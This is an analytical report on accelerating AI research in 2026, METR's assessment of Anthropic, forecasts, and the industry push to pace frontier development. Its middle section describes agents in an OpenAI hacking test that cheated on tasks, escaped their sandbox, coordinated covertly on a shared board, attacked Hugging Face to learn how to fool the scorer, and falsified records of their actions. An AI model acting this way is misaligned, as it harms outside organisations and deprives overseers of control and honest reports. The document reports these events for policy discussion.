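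Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes what agents can do when progress on a safety problem can be scored. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could achieve. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

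### What the companies measured

The same essay gives Anthropic's internal figures on how much AI was speeding up its work. In September, OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Measure | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Code is only part of research |
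| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | More code isn't necessarily better code |
| Anthropic research staff's own estimate of their output with AI | About 4 times as much (median of 130 people) | People tend to overestimate |
| How much Claude could speed up a small training program | 52 times in April 2026, up from 3 times in May 2025 | Anthropic set the goal and the score in advance |
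| Working time of OpenAI's research agents | 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work | Hours aren't results |
| Experiments per active OpenAI experimenter | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | OpenAI also had much more computing power |

Both companies acknowledge most of these doubts and agree that people still choose the direction of research. At OpenAI, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Even when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once in over half the cases.

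Anthropic also tried to measure models' judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models propose a next step. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. That figure overstates Mythos Preview's judgment, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judging model rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

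Anthropic also has a commercial reason to describe its products as extraordinarily productive. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw "some marketing" in the essay along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

### From faster coding to faster progress

A company doesn't make progress eight times as fast because its engineers produce eight times as much code. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

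1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

This is Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher finishes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing group METR, nevertheless concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code was as useful as it had been before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Surveys are a poor way to measure this effect. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because earlier research had shown that people judge such effects badly.

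A better approach is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So progress can speed up because of a new method, even if AI does little of the research.

METR's staff then spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic from the inside. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's main index of capabilities was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 or as high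 as 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

When METR included models from every developer, the speedup fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either way. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

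A doubling could put Anthropic past the threshold for automated research in its own policy. The company said in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's findings meant Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in that assessment or see the redacted evidence.

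### A test of research taste

The companies' figures mostly show how well AI carries out research that people have planned. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI plans experiments. Models were given eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

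The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing power to reach a given score. Frontier models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But the models' final scores didn't speed up in the same way, and doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models were reaching expert results much sooner, but the margin by which they beat those results wasn't growing as fast. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, though none of the human ones did either. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half. Four problems are too few to establish the size of that effect, but real research rarely has a clear score. The test also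 doesn't cover choosing which problem to study.

### Forecasts that moved within months

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence in 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecast timelines had become only slightly shorter.

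METR's report changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In November, they estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in proportional terms, its share is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

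METR's finding was the largest single source for this forecast, so the forecast does not independently confirm it. The group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Either the model was badly wrong, as the group now thinks, or the estimate is too high. If total acceleration were 1.3, the low end of what METR considered unsurprising, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at about 1.2. Still, some of the group's simpler methods, which extend recent trends without assuming that automation speeds them up further, also pointed to 2027 or 2028.

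People inside the companies had reached similar views before METR reported. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios in May that an AI model would more likely than not fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expected the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, and called for "extreme caution".

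### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent received a program and had to use a specific flaw in it to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had left off some of the safeguards on its public products because it wanted to see what the models could do.

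Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into using the intended flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found unintended routes to the internet and to one another, and set up a shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

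The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text by cheating. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got it, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

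Agents divided the work, took assignments from a few coordinators, and sometimes ruined their own chances on a task to get information for the others. Many recognized in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was beyond what they had been asked to do. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in anyway, though a few refused and others objected to particular tactics. Some also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found only small trials of this, aimed at the automated scorer and not at people, but couldn't rule out more.

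The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also gained access to a customer's application on another company's cloud and administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The attacks did not affect OpenAI's customers, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On July 4, agent activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it without knowing that agents had been using it to communicate. The tests resumed within days. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents only on July 20, after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. OpenAI already had software that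 monitors agents' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI later concluded that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI traced the behavior partly to training, where cheating had become more common and had been rewarded. It thinks the secret communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. These are OpenAI's own explanations, and the terms of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues excluded training and safeguards. The investigators had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

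### Anthropic's less severe incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, according to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026). In one case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, according to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents*.

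These incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's, in which the agents often knew their targets were real. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected. The models were doing roughly what the test required, on targets that turned out to be real. The Anthropic cases do show that a careful company can also lose track of where its agents are, as Anthropic did until it went looking. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents, across all the major AI companies, of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions.

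### Could a swarm take over the internet within a year?

Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027, counting from September 2026), a similar but more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

The estimate assumes that abilities keep growing quickly. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, 6 to 12 months would bring as much progress as one to two years did before. If it is only 1.3 times as fast, the same period would bring 8 to 16 months' worth. Nobody knows how much of that progress would improve hacking ability, or how much improvement a swarm would need.

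Amodei also assumes that the agents would be about as badly aligned as OpenAI's were, which looks pessimistic for products already on sale. OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a low average tendency is less reassuring when agents can recruit one another. One agent started the main message board, and hundreds followed that might never have attacked anyone on their own.

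Staying active may be harder for a swarm than breaking in. OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded on July 12 as many of their runs ended. A botnet could outlast the agents that built it, but the swarm would need other computers to run on to keep adapting to defenders. Defenders will have better models too, such as Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic says people now struggle to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

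Taken literally, control of the entire internet within a year seems unlikely. A swarm would have to defeat an enormous variety of systems and hold them while everyone tried to remove it. The estimate is more plausible for a much smaller botnet that could still do enormous damage, at least if a developer again leaves its agents unmonitored. Paul Christiano, whose ideas influenced Anthropic's first safety policy, went further than Amodei. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, but adds that there are many skeptics.

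### What competition has to do with it

OpenAI tested a powerful model before its monitoring was ready and restarted work before it understood what had gone wrong. A company in a hurry might do both, but the published accounts don't show that pressure from rivals was the reason. OpenAI reports that its monitors weren't running on the hacking tests, but it doesn't say that anyone left them off to save time. A company with no rivals could have made the same mistake. Models were already finding ways to cheat on their tasks a decade ago, in simple video games where companies weren't competing to release a product.

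Comparing companies doesn't help much, because every frontier developer has rivals. Stronger evidence would be internal messages in which staff asked for more monitoring and managers refused because of a deadline. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most important training for two weeks and accepted delays to its frontier research, which counts somewhat against the simplest story about racing.

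Competition more clearly limits what outsiders can learn. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable precaution if the information really would help rivals build AI faster. But it also means the public can't check the best evidence on whether AI research is speeding up dangerously, and companies deciding whether to slow down have to guess how fast the others are moving.

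Restrictions on one model may also do little to slow a company down. On August 7, OpenAI required more secure conditions for work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. OpenAI concluded that discussions of the pace of AI must also cover how companies use the computing power they free up.

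## July to September 2026: rival developers call for a slower pace

On July 28, 2026, eight days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that research.

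Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but didn't want a pause yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow them all down together. A government that decided to limit training would need a way to confirm that data centers in other countries were complying, and other governments would have to accept inspections. Nobody could arrange all this in the weeks after an alarming test result.

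Asking only for the option to slow down also allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Another colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development.

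### Who signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of names that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 were anonymous. The count passed 1,200 the next day. On August 4, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, put it at more than 1,300 in a statement calling for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*, 2026).

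Many senior staff signed, including Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that staff of SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's company xAI, were conspicuously missing. He also quoted an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The estimate relies on LinkedIn for the number of employees and covers only the first day, so it is weak evidence of what the other employees thought.

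OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the statement progress but thought it badly understated the danger. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. Tim Fist, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, pointed out that the signatories had neither said what an intervention would look like nor given lawmakers conclusive evidence that one was needed. A short statement probably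 couldn't have done either and still attracted so many signatories. The statement did make it harder for any of these companies to claim that only outsiders were worried.

### What Amodei would do with more time

In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement, resigned with a warning about the threat AI posed to humanity. On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. This reversed the position Amodei had taken in January, as Puel (2026) observed in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*.

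The two developments that changed his mind, faster AI research and the Hugging Face attack, make extra time more valuable but don't make China or a rival company any more willing to wait. He still had to answer his January objections, and he did so with a three-step plan.

Amodei thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that if slowing down delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two, researchers could use that time to advance alignment and greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. For example, they could repeat parts of a model's training with different rewards to find out which rewards led it to cheat. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how people should use AI.

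As in Bostrom's model, the value of that time depends on how fast research reduces the risk. Two years would bring a 20% risk down to about 16% if research cuts it by a tenth each year, but to 5% if research halves it each year. Amodei's phrase "greatly reduce" implies a rate closer to the second.

Under his definition of pacing, companies keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. This sensibly bases the pace on completed safety work rather than fixed dates, but someone still has to decide what counts as adequate.

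| Step | Who has to act | How others could check | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier developer, with governments requiring it of those that don't volunteer | The evaluators watch from inside | They have no power to punish the company |
| Coordination among democracies | Frontier developers in democratic countries, with government support | The same evaluators check every company against common standards and limits | Competition law; the limited American lead over China |
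| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Depends on the agreement, and is hardest for a speed limit | Distrust and secrecy |

Amodei says the steps needn't happen strictly in this order.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access to a developer much like an employee's. Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Amodei gave METR as an example of a suitable organization and committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators whatever its rivals did.

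Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator inside the company could notice what it had left out. To check a promise about pace, the evaluator would also need to see how the company was using all its chips, because when OpenAI limited Astra in August, it mostly moved chips to other models.

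Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Even the power to punish isn't always enough. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had spotted some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

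Karpf's objection is a good reason for evaluators to report to a regulator, but they would be useful even without one. A company can't credibly tell its rivals that it is slowing down if no outsider can check. Evaluators could supply the evidence, but only if they can publish what they find. The following month, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which showed how important that condition is.

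Puel called Amodei's commitment modest but said it was the first unilateral one by an AI lab. The second claim is hard to defend, because Anthropic had held back the first Claude in 2022 and its old safety policy had included a promise to pause unilaterally. Letting METR in required Anthropic to give up much less than either of those did.

### Why competition law stands in the way

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

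The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal among rivals to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good, and a joint promise to train fewer or weaker models could be seen as such a deal. A safety motive might not make the promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous work. Customers who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

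The danger varies a lot with what the companies do:

- They can lobby together for a law, and each can slow down by its own decision, even after reading that a rival intends to.
- They can probably share safety research and agree on common tests, because courts weigh the benefits of such arrangements against any harm to competition. Sharing plans for future models is riskier.
- They would be in the most danger if they agreed among themselves to delay models or cap computing power.

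Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worried that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter companies from even clearly beneficial cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety.

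The companies don't need an exemption for most of Amodei's plan. Any of them could already let in evaluators, publish its incidents or delay a model. But they would be taking a serious legal risk if they privately negotiated an enforceable limit on everyone's rate of progress. Congress could exempt only those limits that a public agency had approved, so that the companies couldn't use the talks to fix prices or divide up customers. Or it could set the limits itself, in which case the companies wouldn't need an exemption because they would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

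### How much time the American lead allows

If American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, the Americans can delay a dangerous level of capability by at most the length of their lead. After that, Chinese developers would reach it first. This holds whether the Americans slow down a little for a long time or a lot for a short time. Amodei accepts this limit. He wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security.

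He wants a year or two, but most estimates in 2026 put the US lead over China at several months, so the second step can't provide that much time by itself. China would also have to slow down, or the United States would first have to lengthen its lead, for instance with tighter export controls.

The newsletter mtslive raised a third possibility in *America First*. The United States needs China's agreement only if China would otherwise overtake it, and China might not do so if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models. But it would be risky for a government to count on this before testing it, and an American slowdown of a few months would be one way to test it.

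### What democracies and China might agree on

For the third step, Amodei described several levels of agreement with authoritarian governments:

1. Governments could ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He considered this the most feasible.
2. They could agree to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
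3. They could set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He considered this harder still.

He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make everyone much safer. He compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent.

The comparison suggests that rivals can reach an agreement without trusting each other, since the United States and the Soviet Union made those treaties while each expected the worst of the other. But an AI agreement would be harder to verify. Missile silos show up in satellite photographs, and a few hidden missiles don't change the balance much when each side has thousands. Satellite photographs can also show a data center, but not whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a better model. Cheating would also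 bring an advantage quickly, because a country that secretly advanced at twice the agreed speed would gain six months on its rival in six months, which is close to the whole American lead.

A US–China hotline for AI incidents would not slow AI down, but it would require less of either side than any of these agreements. Its main use would be to keep one country from mistaking a cyberattack by the other's runaway agents for an act of war. But a government can pass on a warning only if it knows what happened, and OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until eight days after the attack had faded. A hotline would work better if developers also had to report serious incidents to their governments immediately.

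President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were due to meet in late September, according to *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) cautioned that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's progress. That is a reason to slow development so they can catch up, but it also suggests that governments may take too long to arrange a slowdown.

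### Nine hours on September 12

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. By 7 p.m. leaders of three rival companies had endorsed it, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, though they differed in how much of it they endorsed.

| | What he endorsed | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (11 a.m.) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
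| Sam Altman, OpenAI (12:30 p.m.) | The need to pace the frontier | Independent evaluators with employee-like access |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (7 p.m.) | The direction, with details that "need working through" | Nothing specific |

Altman's answer was the most useful because others could later check whether he had kept his word. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he added that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. Amodei wanted governments to go further and require other frontier companies to admit evaluators.

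Musk's support surprised people, since he had not joined the industry's recent calls for a slowdown. He had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but he announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. His agreement in principle was therefore weak evidence of what SpaceX would do. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models, so his support was a smaller change of position than the other two's, but he didn't say whether Google would accept evaluators or a limit on its progress.

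OpenAI and Anthropic also differed over selling shares to the public. The day before the essay appeared, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its sale.

### Doubts about the companies' motives

Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to tell investors that it saw over $30 trillion in potential revenue. Karpf asked in his newsletter why Amodei hadn't delayed the share sale if he was so worried.

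Anthropic's lead gives it a reason to favor a slower pace. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead and can spend less on the next model while it sells the current one. Amodei himself said that one advantage of coordination was that developers would get time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial position. But investors who are paying for rapid growth won't welcome a promise to grow more slowly. The share sale gave Anthropic a large new group of owners who could lose money if the company acted on the warning, though it doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

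David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their call for a slower pace was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain. The test is fair up to a point, because slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage and is therefore better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But that day, Sacks also promoted the argument that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up, so a company that accepted his dare would be doing what he warned against. A company that shared his worry about rivals, and waited for a common rule for that reason, would fail his test.

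The companies also had a political reason to act. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session to respond to the threat from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Political pressure could explain why so many executives spoke up on the same day, but it explains less about the July statement, which hundreds of researchers had signed before Congress took much interest.

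### The White House's response

Trump pushed back against the calls for a slowdown, and his administration didn't want the United States to lose its edge over China. Yet it had already slowed several releases that summer. The export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. According to Nolan, these decisions came with few rules and little transparency. The government was evidently willing to hold back particular models that alarmed it, but it resisted a general commitment to go slower.

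The July statement had tried to make its request easy for such a government to accept by presenting it as "building on work already underway" to monitor new models. Mowshowitz read this as a pitch to the White House. It was still hard to persuade the administration to support an international effort, because it disliked giving other countries a say over important technology.

On September 29 the White House announced an Accord on Super Intelligence. TechSpot described it as a voluntary safety pact and reported that at the same time Trump backed building more data centers. The president and the five main American developers, whose executives met him that month, had agreed on little in the spring, so getting them behind any common safety measures was an achievement.

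But a voluntary pact does not remove the main obstacles to Amodei's second step. A company that breaks it would be embarrassed but not penalized, which is the weakness Karpf saw in embedded evaluators. A president also cannot exempt companies from competition law by approving what they do. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute them for agreeing on a slower pace, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Only Congress could remove that risk, and in November Amodei followed his essay with proposed principles for a law.

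## September to December 2026: what the developers changed

Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace in September, but neither said how much slower. By the end of November, both of their companies had taken steps that people could compare with those statements.

| Measure | Date | What prompted it | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays training its strongest models | September | A model got around safeguards and reached the internet | Lost training time | Very little | Unclear |
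| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Poor results in alignment tests | Sales of a new model | That the model stayed off the market | Two to seven weeks before customers got a newer Astra |
| Anthropic lets in embedded evaluators | October 15 | Amodei's September promise | Exposure of secrets and unflattering findings | What the evaluators publish after redactions | None directly |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | November to January | A higher standard for alignment and security | Part of its lead | Little, unless evaluators confirm it | At least six weeks for one model |
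| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model in capabilities research | Announced November 30 | The risk of recursive self-improvement | Two weeks' use of its best research tool | Little, unless evaluators confirm it | Up to 14 days per model |

### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI's September delay followed an incident in which, Lotz reported, an internal model circumvented security safeguards to get onto the internet. A month earlier, after the Hugging Face attack, the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and begun tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Evidently those changes were either unfinished or not enough.

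Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the September delay covered testing as well as training, and that Altman and Brockman wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost". To check that claim, an outsider would need to know how long the delay lasted and how OpenAI used its chips during it. In August, other models had taken up most of the chips that OpenAI freed by restricting Astra.

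OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company shelved it on September 28 after its own researchers raised concerns, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. It had also shown more deception, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

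Straying from a task is a serious fault in this family of models. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, named Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Shelving the model is better evidence of restraint than the training delay, because customers could see that it never arrived and OpenAI acted on its own test results. But keeping a model off the market doesn't necessarily keep it out of the company's research. The wait was also short, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17 and the October release would have put Astra on the market only 17 to 47 days earlier. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI improved the model's behavior in that time, because they never got to test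 the earlier version.

The next day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for three stages of a model's life. During development, researchers contain models in sandboxes. Before and during internal use, the company tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The rules for internal use address the July failure most directly, because OpenAI already had monitoring software then but wasn't running it on the hacking tests. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It applies these rules to itself, so the independent evaluators Altman promised in September would be the obvious people to check them.

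### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

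SE Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this arrangement couldn't work because METR had too few staff, Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at will, and the two organizations were too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's independence standard rules out evaluators who own its shares, but Gyges would apply the standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

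The first results, published on November 5, were more critical than Gyges might have expected. They came from an investigation that began in August, before Amodei's promise. Bot Mutiny reported that METR had committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

The investigators could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version, from August, acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, the company's best guess was slightly under 2, and it thought the true figure was probably lower, though it considered a total above 2 plausible. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

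Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of progress counts as crossing the threshold for automated research if AI is a plausible cause, and 1.97 is just short of a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

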